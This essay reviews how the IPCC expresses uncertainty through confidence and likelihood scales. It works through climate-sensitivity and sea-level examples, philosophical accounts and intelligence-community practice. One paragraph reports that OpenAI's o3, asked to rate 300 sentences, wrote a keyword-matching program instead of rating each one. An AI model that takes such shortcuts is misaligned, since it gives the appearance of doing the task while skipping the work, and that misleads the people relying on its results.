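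Under the proposal, authors would no longer convert their ratings of evidence and agreement into a confidence level, a step that Janzwood's interviewees handled in different ways. The proposal also replaces the word "confidence", which sounds like a probability, with a phrase that Working Group I used in 2001. However, a single rating cannot show whether evidence is missing or conflicting. A confidence level has the same weakness, but the current rules let authors publish the two underlying ratings instead.

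The IPCC used the 2017 article but did not take this advice, and it kept all the scales. For the Sixth Assessment Report, the IPCC adapted the article's diagram of how authors rate a finding. In another chapter, it reproduced the diagram as the framework for both the Fifth and Sixth reports and referred readers to the 2010 guidance for details.

In the introduction to Working Group I's 2021 summary, the IPCC said that key findings could be statements of fact or come with a level of confidence. Two of the summary's most important findings combine confidence with likelihood, and neither fits the 2010 rules neatly.

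### Climate sensitivity: one range, two confidence ratings

The 2021 summary puts the "very likely" range of equilibrium climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from doubled carbon dioxide, "between 2°C (high confidence) and 5°C (medium confidence)". The best estimate is 3°C, with a "likely range of 2.5°C to 4°C (high confidence)".

The upper end has been the weak point for a long time:

| Report | Likely range | Low values | High values |
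|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 2 to 4.5°C | Very unlikely below 1.5°C | No probability given |
| 2013 | 1.5 to 4.5°C (high confidence) | Extremely unlikely below 1°C (high confidence) | Very unlikely above 6°C (medium confidence) |
| 2021 | 2.5 to 4°C (high confidence) | Very likely range starts at 2°C (high confidence) | Very likely range ends at 5°C (medium confidence) |

Working Group I explained the difference in its chapter on the subject. The authors had several lines of evidence: the physical processes that amplify or dampen warming, temperature records since the 19th century, climates of the distant past, and relationships between climate sensitivity and things scientists can observe today. All of these helped rule out values below 1.5°C, but none could rule out values above 5°C, so the authors gave the 5°C bound medium confidence and the other bounds high confidence.

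High values of climate sensitivity are harder to exclude than low ones because the same error in estimating how much heat the planet sheds moves the result further up than down. Sensitivity is roughly the extra heat that doubled carbon dioxide traps, divided by the extra heat that the planet sheds for each degree of warming. If the first figure is 4 watts per square metre and the second is 1.3, the sensitivity is 4 / 1.3, or about 3.1°C. If the planet actually sheds 0.5 watts more per degree, the sensitivity falls to 4 / 1.8, or about 2.2°C. If it sheds 0.5 watts less, the sensitivity rises to 4 / 0.8, or 5°C, which is about twice as large a change.

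The split rating is harder to interpret. "Very likely" applies to the whole range and means there is at least a 90% chance that the true value lies inside it. If the remaining 10% is divided evenly, there is a 5% chance each of a value below 2°C and of one above 5°C. Medium confidence in the upper end suggests that the second 5% is less certain, and that doubt also affects the probability given for the whole range. If the chance of a value above 5°C should really be 15%, the range would hold only 80% of the probability and would no longer qualify as "very likely".

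Read strictly, the 2010 rule allows a likelihood only with high or very high confidence, and only the "likely" range meets that requirement. Under the looser reading that the drafters gave in 2011, the "very likely" range is also acceptable because the authors stated its confidence level.

An earlier version of the diagram in the chapter that explains the scales used climate sensitivity as an example and gave the likelihoods without confidence ratings. In corrections dated 6 August 2021, the IPCC (2021) replaced the example's wording with that of the approved summary, which included the ratings. Without them, readers applying the 2010 rule would have inferred that the authors had at least high confidence in the 5°C bound, which they did not.

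The looser reading seems better in this case. Under the strict rule or Janzwood's version of it, the authors would probably have had to leave out the upper bound of the "very likely" range. Planners would then have had no number for the most dangerous values, as in 2007. "5°C (medium confidence)" at least gives them a figure and a warning that further research may change it.

### Sea level: a likely range and a higher outcome

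Working Group I reported the less certain part of its sea level projection in a separate statement. For a scenario with very high emissions, its 2021 summary gives a likely rise of 0.63 to 1.01 metres by 2100, relative to the 1995 to 2014 average, with medium confidence. It adds that a rise approaching 2 metres (low confidence) cannot be ruled out because of deep uncertainty about how ice sheets behave. "Deep uncertainty" here means that experts do not know, or cannot agree on, which models or probabilities to use.

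The authors explained that the likely range covers only processes they could project with at least medium confidence. It leaves out some processes that might quickly break up the Antarctic ice sheet, such as the collapse of tall ice cliffs after the floating ice in front of them has gone. The summary's sea-level chart includes a dashed line for projections with these processes added. The line marks the 83rd percentile, meaning that 83% of those projections fall below it, and reaches about 1.6 metres in 2100. In a note, the authors explained that the line is not part of a likely range because they had low confidence in the projections.

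The authors' treatment of the higher outcome follows the 2010 guidance well. They gave it low confidence and no likelihood. In line with the guidance, they reserved the low rating for a matter of major concern and explained why.

The likely range carries only medium confidence, so, like the upper end of climate sensitivity, it fails the strict rule and passes the looser one. It would also pass under criterion D, which lets authors attach a likelihood to a range without requiring a particular level of confidence.

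A planner who reads only the likely range could easily underestimate the danger. "Likely" leaves up to a 34% chance of a value outside the range, and if half of that lies above it, there is a 17% chance of more than 1.01 metres. But this figure leaves out the fast ice processes. Suppose, purely for illustration, that they have a 20% chance of starting in time to push the rise above 1.01 metres. The overall chance of exceeding that level would then be

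0.2 + 0.8 × 17% = 33.6%

which is almost twice as high. The chance of a rise inside the range would fall from 66% to about 53%, and the range would no longer be "likely". Nobody knows the right figure to use in place of 20%, which is why the authors did not calculate one. A town that builds a sea wall still has to act as if it had some figure in mind.

The statement about 2 metres also leaves unclear what the authors have low confidence in. The rating makes more sense as a judgement of the projections that produced the number, since the authors can hardly have low confidence that they are unable to rule the outcome out. A reader who takes it as a judgement of the outcome will conclude that the outcome is unlikely, although the authors gave no probability.

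The report's vocabulary adds to the risk of misreading. It groups such cases under "low-likelihood, high-impact outcomes", but its glossary includes outcomes whose probability is "not well known" as well as those whose probability is low. In its August 2021 corrections, the IPCC changed "low-likelihood scenarios" to "low-likelihood outcomes" in one caption, but kept the adjective.

IPCC authors reported the same kind of problem differently in the two findings. For climate sensitivity, they gave a probability for the uncertain end of the range and lowered their confidence in it. For sea level, they left the poorly understood processes out of the range and described them separately. The second approach keeps doubtful material from distorting the range, but it works only if readers see both statements. News reports and planning documents that quote the range alone omit the most important qualification.

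### After the Sixth Assessment

Any new uncertainty guidance for the Seventh Assessment Report would be the first since 2010. According to the IPCC (2026), experts were due to review the first draft of its Working Group I report between 10 August and 2 October 2026, and the other two groups' drafts from early October. The Synthesis Report is due by late 2029, but governments have not agreed on dates for the reports that feed into it.

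The preprint *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation* proposes a stricter way to assign confidence levels to findings from quantitative studies of what climate policies achieved after they came into force. Working Groups II and III use such studies. The preprint argues that confidence ratings often rest on expert judgement that nobody else could replicate. It proposes that IPCC authors start instead from systematic reviews, which search for all the relevant studies by a published method and then combine the results. Where no such review exists, it suggests intermediate steps.

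This would make it easier to check why one policy received "high confidence" and another "medium". It would do less to address Roger Jones's objection that social scientists may disagree because they start from different assumptions. A systematic review can show that studies conflict, but someone still has to judge whether the conflict is a weakness in the evidence or a reasonable difference in approach. The method also suits policies with a track record but not forecasts about policies no country has tried.

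If confidence ratings followed consistently from the evidence, an outsider with the same evidence should be able to predict them. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2023), in *CLIMATEX*, ran a version of this test on language models. They collected 8,094 sentences with confidence ratings from the three Working Group reports of the Sixth Assessment, hid the ratings, and had models rate 300 of the sentences as low, medium, high or very high confidence. They left out "very low confidence" because it hardly ever appears in the final reports.

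Random guessing would be right about 25% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 44% without any examples and 47% with four, compared with 36% for three people without climate expertise. The models tended to overstate confidence in findings rated low or medium. They did better on the Working Group I report, which was published before one model's training cutoff, than on the two later reports, so they may have memorized some of the ratings, although the difference in subject matter could also explain part of the gap.

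*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) reports a second test, in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 48.7% without web search and 89.3% with it. The paper concludes that access to evidence matters more than reasoning. But the IPCC reports are online, with the ratings printed after the sentences they apply to, so a model that can search the web could look up the answer. Although the result is good evidence that the model could find the IPCC's rating, it does little to show that the model could have reached the same rating from the underlying research.

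The researchers also varied how long a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, could reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 41.7% with no reasoning to 45.0% with a little, dropped to 35.7% with more, and returned to 41.7% with the maximum. The claim in the title that extra reasoning impairs calibration therefore fits the middle of the range better than the whole range.

Another model, OpenAI's o3, was given 300 sentences to rate. Instead of rating them one by one, it wrote a short program that looked for certain words. The program conflated likelihood with confidence by assigning "high confidence" to sentences containing "very likely" and "low confidence" to those containing "unlikely". It was still right 40.7% of the time, more often than the three human volunteers.

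Newer models have overtaken all of these, so the scores are weak evidence of what AI can do in late 2026. The test's design is a more lasting problem, because a single sentence does not contain the evidence behind its rating, and Lacombe and colleagues never measured how well climate experts would do at the same task. A fairer test would give models and experts the studies that a chapter team assessed, withhold the IPCC reports, and compare their ratings.

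## What a confidence rating means: the theoretical dispute

The IPCC authors Janzwood interviewed disagreed about whether "very likely" was their final judgement or only the result of an analysis they still had to judge. The 2010 guidance does not settle this. Mastrandrea and colleagues define confidence as a judgement about the "validity" of a finding, but if the finding already has a probability, it is unclear what a judgement about its validity adds. Philosophers and risk analysts have proposed several answers, and some think it adds nothing.

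### The case for a single number

In standard decision theory, often called Bayesian, a person gives each possible outcome of an action a single probability, multiplies it by how good or bad the outcome would be, and adds up the results. The best action is the one with the highest total, or expected value. Doubts about the evidence can affect the decision only by changing the probabilities, so a separate confidence rating has no use. Bradley, Helgeson and Hill (2017), in *Climate Change Assessments: Confidence, Probability and Decision*, cite the philosopher John Broome as a defender of this view. Broome advises people without firm probabilities to keep the theory and "do your best with probabilities and values".

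Putting numbers on the confidence ratings would not rescue them. Suppose that one model puts the chance of a flood at 10% and another puts it at 40%, and that the authors trust the first model three times as much. The combined probability is

0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 40% = 17.5%

If the flood would cost $100 million, the expected loss is $17.5 million, whether the authors average the probabilities or the losses. Bradley and colleagues point out that the two methods give the same result for any set of probabilities with numerical weights. A decision-maker who has the average no longer needs the weights.

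Kandlikar and colleagues had made a similar point less formally in 2005, arguing that a likelihood already contains a level of confidence. Jebeile and Drouet (2014), in *Treatment of uncertainties in the IPCC*, also thought the two scales came from conflicting methods. They compared the scales with formal theories of rationality to see whether anything justified having both, and how the IPCC could avoid using both.

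The argument is strong for someone who has to act now on their own judgement, but the people who write an IPCC report are not the people who act on it. Suppose two reports both say that a type of embankment has a 70% chance of surviving a severe flood, one after studying 10 embankments and the other after studying 1,000. A government then checks 10 of its own after such a flood and finds that only 5 survived. If it pools the results, it gets 12 out of 20 (60%) with the first report and 705 out of 1,010 (about 70%) with the second, so even a strict Bayesian would want to know how much evidence was behind the original 70%.

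The deeper disagreement is about caution. Many people would rather bet on a coin they know is fair than on one nobody has examined, whether they are betting on heads or tails. No single probability for the unexamined coin can explain both preferences, because heads and tails would each need a probability below 50%. A Bayesian concludes that these people are making a mistake, but Bradley and colleagues think they are being reasonable, and that a government may refuse to base an expensive policy on a probability that is mostly guesswork.

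### Strength of knowledge and resilience

In *An Evaluation of the Treatment of Risk and Uncertainties in the IPCC*, the risk analysts Aven and Renn (2015) review the 2010 guidance and argue that experts should state the strength of their knowledge with every probability. In their view, a probability is always a judgement given some background knowledge, written P(A | K), and readers cannot tell from the number whether K is solid or mostly assumption. The IPCC requires less, because its authors can omit the confidence level when it is high or very high.

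Suppose an engineer calculates a 1% chance per year that a river will overtop an embankment, assuming that the embankment is as high as the plans show. If there is a 10% chance that it is lower, and a lower one would be overtopped in one year out of five, the overall chance is

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%

Someone who wants a single number would publish 2.9%, which takes this doubt into account. But readers couldn't tell from that number that a surveyor could measure the embankment in an afternoon and change the figure to either 1% or 20%. The calculation also works only for doubts that the engineer has thought of and can put a number on.

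The website Understanding Uncertainty notes that evidence-based medicine has long had to make a similar distinction between the estimated effect of a treatment and the quality of the evidence for it, because a large but badly conducted database analysis can produce a very precise estimate. The website therefore supported the InterAcademy Council's call for a rating of the underlying science, but was not convinced by the scale the Council proposed.

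The philosopher Eric Winsberg gave a more specific account in 2018, which Harris (2021) describes and criticises in *Conceptualizing Uncertainty*, a doctoral thesis on the IPCC framework. For Winsberg, a likelihood gives the range of credences, or degrees of belief, that the IPCC authors consider rational. Confidence expresses how likely their consensus about those credences is to survive future developments. On this reading, "likely (medium confidence)" means roughly "we would now say at least 66%, but we might well say something else in ten years".

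That would be useful to a government deciding whether to wait for better science, and it would capture the difference that Myles Allen saw in 2004 between the warming rate and the monsoon. But Harris doubts that anyone knows how to assess the resilience of such a belief. Philosophers usually illustrate resilience with coins, where more tosses reveal a fixed chance of heads. Climate sensitivity involves no such chance, so Harris argues that the coin examples do not show that the idea works for climate sensitivity.

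Resilience also depends on which evidence arrives. If somebody tosses a fair coin and covers it, the 50% probability of heads is very well supported, but one look at the coin will change it to 0 or 100%. A poorly supported estimate can last for decades because nobody funds research on the subject. A forecast of whether experts will change their minds therefore often agrees with a rating of their evidence, but the two are not quite the same.

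Harris also objects that the IPCC often gives findings a confidence rating without a likelihood. In 2013, Working Group I projected with "low confidence" that thawing permafrost would release 50 to 250 billion tonnes of carbon this century under very high emissions. If confidence is the resilience of a credence, readers need to know the credence, but Working Group I did not say whether it thought the range was likely, very likely or virtually certain. Winsberg's account can at best explain the findings that carry both terms.

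### What kind of number a likelihood is

All of these accounts assume that a likelihood is somebody's degree of belief. Roger Jones, the IPCC author who criticised the 2010 grid, called likelihood "ontological" and confidence "epistemological". Harris takes this to mean that likelihood describes an objective chance in the world, and confidence describes how sure the authors are that they have got the chance right. This reading clearly separates the two scales, but it gives no reason to withhold a likelihood when confidence is low. Someone with only medium confidence that a coin is heavily biased towards heads should say exactly that, because leaving out "heavily biased" would remove the content of the finding. The reading also fails for climate sensitivity, which has one value that scientists do not know.

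Dethier (2023), in *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports*, looked at where the numbers came from. Some come from Bayesian studies, which calculate how probable a hypothesis is after seeing the data. Others come from classical statistics, whose intervals only describe how often the method captures the true value. Statisticians warn against treating these as the same thing, but the IPCC combines them. In its 2021 report, Working Group I used three studies of how much warming humans had caused by 2010–2019:

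| Source | Warming caused by humans (°C) |
|---|---|
| A Bayesian study | 0.89–1.17 |
| A classical study | 0.92–1.30 |
| A third study | 0.94–1.22 |
| Working Group I's "likely" range | 0.8–1.3 |

The authors took the smallest range, in tenths of a degree, that covered the ranges from all three studies. Each study's range would count as "very likely" on its own terms, but the authors called the combined range only "likely".

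Dethier concludes that an IPCC likelihood is a score between 0 and 1 for how compatible a hypothesis is with the evidence, according to the best method the authors have, rather than a degree of belief or a long-run frequency. On this view, the authors use a confidence rating to report how reliable they consider that method. If this is correct, the argument for a single number fails at its first step, because the likelihood is not a final judgement that takes every doubt into account.

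Dethier also suggests a rule for handling uncertainties that the statistics leave out, a problem that divided author teams in 2007. If authors know that such an uncertainty would weaken the result, they should lower the likelihood. If they do not know which way it would change the result, they should keep the likelihood as it is and lower the confidence. The rule is simple enough for authors to follow, and readers would know what each adjustment meant.

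If likelihoods are compatibility scores, nobody can safely multiply one by the cost of a flood to estimate the expected loss. Dethier accepts this, but replies that the statistical methods involve so many simplifications that their outputs were never fit for that use without great care. The account also does not cover everything the IPCC allows. As Harris notes, the 2010 documents recommend formal elicitation to obtain "subjective probabilities" for key results, and those would be degrees of belief in the ordinary sense. A likelihood rating also starts to look like a degree of belief when authors lower it from "very likely" to "likely" because they distrust the method.

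### Confidence as a set of nested ranges

Bradley and colleagues instead start from decisions, asking what a government could do with a finding such as "likely (medium confidence)". They build on a five-step decision model that one of them, Brian Hill, published in 2013.

1. **Replace the single probability with a set.** The authors keep every probability that they consider reasonable given the evidence. For rain tomorrow, their best estimate might be anything from 40 to 60%.
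2. **Add wider sets around it.** They may be more confident that the probability lies between 30 and 70%, and more confident still that it lies between 10 and 90%. Each set contains the previous one.
3. **Attach a confidence level to each set.** The levels only need an order. Nobody has to say how much more confidence "high" expresses than "medium", which suits the IPCC's scale because it has no numbers.
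4. **Let the stakes choose the set.** The more there is to lose or gain, the more confidence the decision-maker requires. How quickly the requirement rises depends on how cautious they are. They then use the smallest set that meets it.
5. **Apply a decision rule to that set.** One option is "maximin expected utility". For each action, the decision-maker works out the expected result under every probability in the set, notes the worst one, and picks the action whose worst expected result is best.

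The model's fourth step departs from ordinary expected value. Bradley and colleagues compare building a nuclear plant near a town with riding a bus without a ticket. Both combine a probable gain with a small, uncertain chance of a bad outcome. If every gain and loss from the plant were 100,000 times that from the bus ride, expected value would recommend the same choice in both cases. Under the model, someone can accept a rough estimate for the bus but demand a much better one for the plant.

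### Two flood barriers

Suppose that a village and a city both stand on the Arne, the invented river used earlier, and that each is considering a flood barrier. The city's barrier would cost $100 million and would prevent $1 billion of damage if a major flood came in the next 30 years. In the village, both figures are a thousand times smaller: $100,000 for the barrier and $1 million for the damage. Hydrologists give the same probabilities for both places:

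| Confidence | Probability of a major flood | Highest expected loss without a barrier: city | Village |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 4–8% | $80 million | $80,000 |
| High | 2–15% | $150 million | $150,000 |
| Very high | 1–30% | $300 million | $300,000 |

The village has little at stake and decides that medium confidence is enough. At worst, its expected loss without a barrier is $80,000, less than the cost of building one, so it does not build. The city decides that it needs high confidence. Its expected loss could then be as much as $150 million, more than the barrier costs, so it builds. If the city had settled for medium confidence, it would not have built a barrier.

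A planner who used only a best estimate of 6% would calculate expected losses of $60 million and $60,000, and would build neither barrier.

A Bayesian can object that a billion-dollar loss might ruin the city and so be more than a thousand times as bad as the village's loss. Expected value would then treat the two places differently even without confidence levels. This is a good answer to the example in dollars, but Bradley and colleagues state their case in terms of how bad the outcomes really are, after any such correction, and they still think more caution is reasonable when all the stakes are larger. The two sides disagree about what is rational, which calculation can't settle.

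The result also depends on the decision rule. Under maximin, the city considers only the worst case, which many people find too cautious. If the city instead averages the highest and lowest expected losses, it gets $85 million at high confidence and does not build, but it gets $155 million at very high confidence and builds.

Demanding more confidence does not always favour building a flood barrier. If the main uncertainty were whether a new kind of barrier might jam and make a flood worse, a wider range of probabilities would count against building it.

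### What authors would have to report

In an IPCC report, the hydrologists would normally publish one line of that table. Bradley and colleagues found no case of authors giving probabilities for the same outcome at two confidence levels, and the guidance did not specify which level to choose. Under a strict reading of the 2010 rules, the hydrologists would publish only a range in which they had high confidence, although the village needed the narrower range.

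The model therefore mainly requires authors to report more than one range where they can. Bradley and colleagues illustrate this with the 2013 finding, made with medium confidence, that a climate sensitivity above 6°C was "very unlikely" (at most 10%). In their invented set of probability curves, the upper limit at high confidence is 20%. From the published findings, a reader can deduce only a much weaker high-confidence limit of 34%, because the range of 1.5 to 4.5°C was rated "likely" (at least 66%) with high confidence.

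Authors would often need numbers for this, because the likelihood words are too coarse. On the Arne, 2–15% and 1–30% would both be described as "unlikely".

Choosing a single confidence level is also partly a value judgement, since it suggests to readers how much confidence they should require. Bradley and colleagues would like policymakers to say at the start of an assessment which levels they would find useful. They admit that authors cannot report every finding at every level.

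The model also provides a rule for combining ratings, which the IPCC lacks. If one finding has high confidence and another has medium confidence, both hold throughout the medium-confidence set, so a summary that joins them should get medium confidence. The probabilities have to be combined separately. Suppose one team has high confidence that low rainfall is likely, and another has high confidence that low temperatures are likely. The chance of both could be as low as 66% + 66% − 100%, or 32%, so the combination may not be likely.

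In Bradley and colleagues' model, a list of high-confidence findings has high confidence as a whole, however long it is. They acknowledge that some people will find this implausible. If "high confidence" meant something like a 90% chance of being right, a list of ten independent findings would be entirely right only about 35% of the time. The model avoids a contradiction because it does not treat confidence as a probability, but it would mislead authors who privately think of confidence that way.

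The model also supports the IPCC experts who gave wider ranges for "medium confidence" phrases in the 2018 survey, at least if they required high confidence. It does not specify how much wider the ranges should be.

### Objections to the model

*The IPCC Uncertainty Framework: What Some Decision Makers Want (and Why They Shouldn't)* argues that the IPCC could not put the model into practice. It first objects that the model does not specify what kind of probabilities it uses. If they are objective chances, the model is coherent but does not suit climate science, where the spread in estimates mostly reflects missing knowledge. If they are degrees of belief, author teams would need a collection of probability curves, each taking all the evidence into account. Few such curves exist even for climate sensitivity, which scientists have studied in this way for decades, and there may be none for monsoon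 rainfall.

The paper also objects that nobody has a principled way to rank the curves. Two curves may differ because they rest on different assumptions, and it is unclear why one should count as more plausible. Researchers usually test how much the answer changes when an assumption changes, without sorting the results into levels.

A third objection is to the claim by Bradley and colleagues that confidence expresses the weight of evidence. All the sets rest on the same body of research, so if confidence measured the weight of that research, every set should receive the same rating.

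This last objection is the easiest to answer, because the same research can support different claims to different degrees. Ten studies might all imply that the chance of a flood is below 15%, while only two of them are precise enough to imply that it is below 8%. The wider claim then has more evidence behind it, although nobody has done any new research.

Bradley, Helgeson and Hill (2025) reply to a comment that recommended against their proposal in *Navigating confidence–precision trade-offs in assessment*. They defend trading precision for confidence and attribute the opposition to an "overzealous Bayesianism" that does not suit the IPCC's situation. They also deny that authors have to start by sorting a collection of curves, and add that a version of that procedure appeared in the Sixth Assessment Report anyway.

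That precedent is a good answer to the claim that no author team could use the procedure, but it is weaker evidence that two teams would rank the same curves the same way. Bradley and colleagues themselves wrote in 2017 that the IPCC would need a common confidence scale, so that one group's "high" meant the same as another's. The IPCC has no such scale. Without one, the city on the Arne cannot know whether the hydrologists' "high confidence" is the level it decided to require. The city would still be better off with several ranges than with one, because it could see how quickly the upper limit rises as the experts become more careful.

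### Can evidence and agreement share one rating?

IPCC authors combine evidence and agreement into a confidence level, and Mach and colleagues proposed replacing both with a single rating of understanding. Wüthrich (2016), in *Conceptualizing uncertainty*, found serious conceptual problems in the framework, even when it is interpreted charitably, and traced them to untenable assumptions about how to combine evidence. One puzzle is that the framework allows evidence to be robust while agreement is low, which Harris quotes Wüthrich as calling odd if scientists base their judgements on the available evidence.

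Harris goes further and argues that only the evidence should count. Assessing the evidence requires expert judgement, but agreement should not get a separate rating. IPCC authors assess agreement mostly by looking at whether the published studies point the same way, and those studies are already part of the evidence. They do not survey scientists to find out how many accept a finding.

Suppose that gauge records, old flood marks and layers of river mud all show that floods on the Arne have doubled in frequency since 1960. Half of the specialists blame the warmer climate, and the other half blame drains that farmers laid upstream over the same period. The evidence for the doubling is robust, but it fits both explanations equally well, so it gives little support to the claim that warming has made floods more frequent. An author team making that claim might still report "robust evidence, low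 agreement" if it rated the evidence for the doubling. Once the team rates the evidence for the claim about warming, this odd combination disappears, as Wüthrich's argument would predict.

More data does not always remove disagreement. The specialists could agree on every fact about the river and still disagree about whether a barrier is worth building, because some of them care more about the wetlands it would destroy. In that case, the low agreement comes from a value judgement inside the finding, and the remedy is to separate the judgement from the facts. Specialists may also reject apparently good evidence out of habit, or because they have noticed a flaw that the authors missed. A low rating for agreement would at least alert readers to ask why the specialists disagree.

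The two ratings are worth keeping visible for another reason, even if robust evidence with low agreement is rare. Bradley and colleagues use a more extreme version of the coin example with two disagreeing witnesses, in which half of a group of experts are sure that the coin will land heads and half are sure that it will land tails. A single low rating might be enough for choosing how cautiously to bet on one toss.

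But if half the experts think the coin always lands heads and the other half think it always lands tails, someone who trusts both halves equally would put the probability of ten heads in a row at 50%, compared with about 9% for the unexamined coin. A single toss would also settle the experts' dispute, whereas it would take dozens to estimate the unexamined coin's bias well.

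## How intelligence, food safety and biodiversity assessors handle the same problem

Intelligence analysts also have to report probabilities that rest on thin or conflicting evidence. In October 2002, American analysts judged with "high confidence" that Iraq was continuing its chemical, biological, nuclear and missile programmes. The judgement was wrong, and its meaning was unclear. Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making*, point out that it could have meant either that the claim was about 90% likely to be true, or that it was only about 60% likely but most analysts agreed it was probably correct.

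### US intelligence: one rating per sentence

In 2004, Congress responded to the intelligence failure on Iraq and the 9/11 attacks by requiring checks on whether intelligence reports expressed uncertainty properly. A 2007 directive told analysts to state their level of confidence but did not define it, according to a paper by the National Intelligence University (2024), which trains US intelligence staff. Most agencies settled on high, moderate and low confidence but disagreed about the criteria. Senior officials who read the reports complained that the confidence statements were confusing. In 2013, Robert Cardillo, a deputy director of national intelligence, told the analysts who write for the president to put probability and confidence in separate statements.

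This became a rule for all US intelligence agencies in 2015. The current version of Intelligence Community Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), comes from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and has seven bands of probability. Britain also uses seven:

| US terms | Probability | British term | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | above 0 to about 5% |
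| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | about 10–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | about 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | about 40% to below 50% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely or probable | about 55–75% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | about 80–90% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | about 95% to below 100% |

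Each probability range on the American intelligence scale starts where the previous one ends, so an outcome with a 97% chance is "almost certain" but not "likely". The IPCC's ranges overlap, and its "likely" includes that outcome. "Very likely" starts at 80% on the American scale and at 90% on the IPCC's.

Under the directive, analysts may base their confidence on the logic and evidence behind a judgement, including the quantity and quality of their sources, and on how well they understand the topic. If they state a confidence level, they "must not combine" it with a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. The National Intelligence University gives an invented example of how to separate the two: "Sylvania probably will invade Freedonia tomorrow. We have moderate confidence in this judgment, because . . ." The IPCC's "very likely" range for climate sensitivity would break the rule because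 it has a confidence rating in brackets after each end.

Analysts can use the second sentence to give a reason and to make clear which claim the confidence level applies to. However, the rule does not specify whether readers should adjust "probably" after reading "moderate confidence". The National Intelligence University's 2019 paper concluded that the rule had not ended the confusion. Agencies were still revising their instructions in December 2018, and analysts appeared to choose "moderate" by default for most reports, which would make the rating uninformative. The paper set out four options (better guidance, a more rigorous version of the scale, a replacement, or no change) and asked intelligence staff which they preferred.

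The paper also calls it "nonsensical" to say that Sylvania will almost certainly invade and then express low confidence in that judgement. Kandlikar and colleagues had made the same objection about a forecast of rain.

Friedman and Zeckhauser describe a case from 2007, when CIA director Michael Hayden briefed President George W. Bush on a nuclear reactor that Syria was building at al-Kibar. Hayden had no doubt that the reactor was part of a weapons programme, but he gave that judgement "low confidence" because analysts could not find the programme's other parts. Bush replied that his policy required an imminent threat and decided not to strike.

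Pairing near-certainty with "low confidence" makes sense if "low confidence" describes the basis for the near-certainty. A doctor can be almost certain that a patient does not have a rare disease simply because few people have it. A second doctor can reach the same probability after many tests, but only the second doctor has much evidence about this patient.

### Britain: a rating with an explanation

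*Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), by the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), describes the current British system. Analysts use the "probability yardstick" shown above to express how likely a statement is, and they rate their confidence in the statement separately. PHIA chose terms and ranges to match ordinary readers' understanding as closely as possible, an approach researchers have also suggested for the IPCC. The yardstick has gaps between its bands and no term for exactly even odds.

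The confidence rating is high, moderate or low, and analysts judge it under three headings:

- **Information base** covers the sources behind the assessment.
- **Analytical rigour** covers how analysts examined that information.
- **Complexity and volatility** covers the subject itself, including how quickly the situation is changing.

The IPCC's rules have no direct counterpart to the last of these. An analyst with excellent satellite images of a fast-moving battle might have to give a lower rating than one with equally good images of a dormant border. PHIA wants the rating to reflect both how sound an assessment is and how stable it is, so it combines the strength of the evidence with something close to the resilience that Eric Winsberg proposed as the meaning of IPCC confidence.

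The drawback is that "moderate confidence" could mean that the sources are poor or that events are moving quickly, and a government can fix only the first by collecting more information. British analysts therefore add a statement explaining what remains uncertain, how it affects the judgement and, where appropriate, what would increase their confidence. This statement serves some of the same purposes as the IPCC's traceable account, but it appears with the rating instead of in a long chapter that few ministers will read.

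Agreement among experts is not one of the three headings. In its common analytical standards, PHIA (2025) instead tells analysts to inform readers about significant differences between departments that they cannot resolve, and ODNI has a similar rule. The 2002 report on Iraq contained such a dissent from State Department analysts, who disputed that Iraq's purchase of aluminium tubes showed an intention to enrich uranium. Readers would not have learned who disagreed, or about what, from a rating of "low agreement".

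### Splitting confidence into three

Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that a single confidence level hides three separate things:

- **Reliability of available evidence** is the extent to which a judgement rests on facts about the case instead of prior assumptions.
- **Range of reasonable opinion** is how far apart the plausible estimates of the probability are.
- **Responsiveness to new information** is how much analysts expect further work to change their judgement, given the time and money available.

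How reliable and widely accepted an estimate is can differ from how much new information would change it. If somebody tosses a fair coin and covers it, the 50% estimate for heads is reliable and undisputed, but looking at the coin will replace it with certainty. Any estimate of the chance of a war between the United States and China within ten years is speculative and open to dispute, but another month of study would probably not change it much.

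The difference affects when to act. In autumn 2010, intelligence officials told President Barack Obama that Osama bin Laden might be living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, and Obama asked for more information. By the following spring, they had run out of practical ways to get it. The analysts still disagreed. The head of the CIA's bin Laden team put the probability that he was there at 95%, and the agency's deputy director put it at 60%. According to Friedman and Zeckhauser, the only major part of the uncertainty that had changed was the prospect of learning more, and this decided the timing of the raid.

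Friedman and Zeckhauser had earlier used the same debate in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* to argue that analysts can always condense a range of probabilities into a single, clearer estimate. The two positions are compatible, because a president can use a single estimate of the odds and still want to know whether waiting a month would improve it.

In August 2016, the researchers tested the three-way split on 223 national security professionals, most of them American military officers, at the National War College in Washington. Each participant read about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a restriction on air travel. In the rescue scenario, analysts put the chance that the hostages were in a certain compound at either 60% or 75%. They also said whether they had little or a lot of reliable evidence, whether they disagreed significantly or minimally, and whether further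 investigation could substantially change their assessment. The researchers varied each statement at random. Participants then rated, on seven-point scales, whether to approve the action, whether to gather more information first, whether acting would be ethically problematic and whether it would be hard to defend in public.

The probability and all three kinds of confidence each affected at least two of the four answers. Reliability of evidence narrowly missed statistical significance for approval of the action (p = 0.06). Responsiveness had its largest effect on the wish to gather more information, at twice the size of its effect on any other answer. The average support for waiting shows how it interacted with disagreement:

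| | Analysts disagree a lot | Analysts disagree little |
|---|---|---|
| More study could change the estimate | 5.32 | 5.19 |
| More study would not change it much | 5.01 | 4.31 |

Disagreement among the analysts made almost no difference when more study might help. When more study would not help, participants were still reluctant to act if the analysts disagreed. Friedman and Zeckhauser had expected disagreement to matter most for the ethical and political questions, but it most affected how much participants wanted more information.

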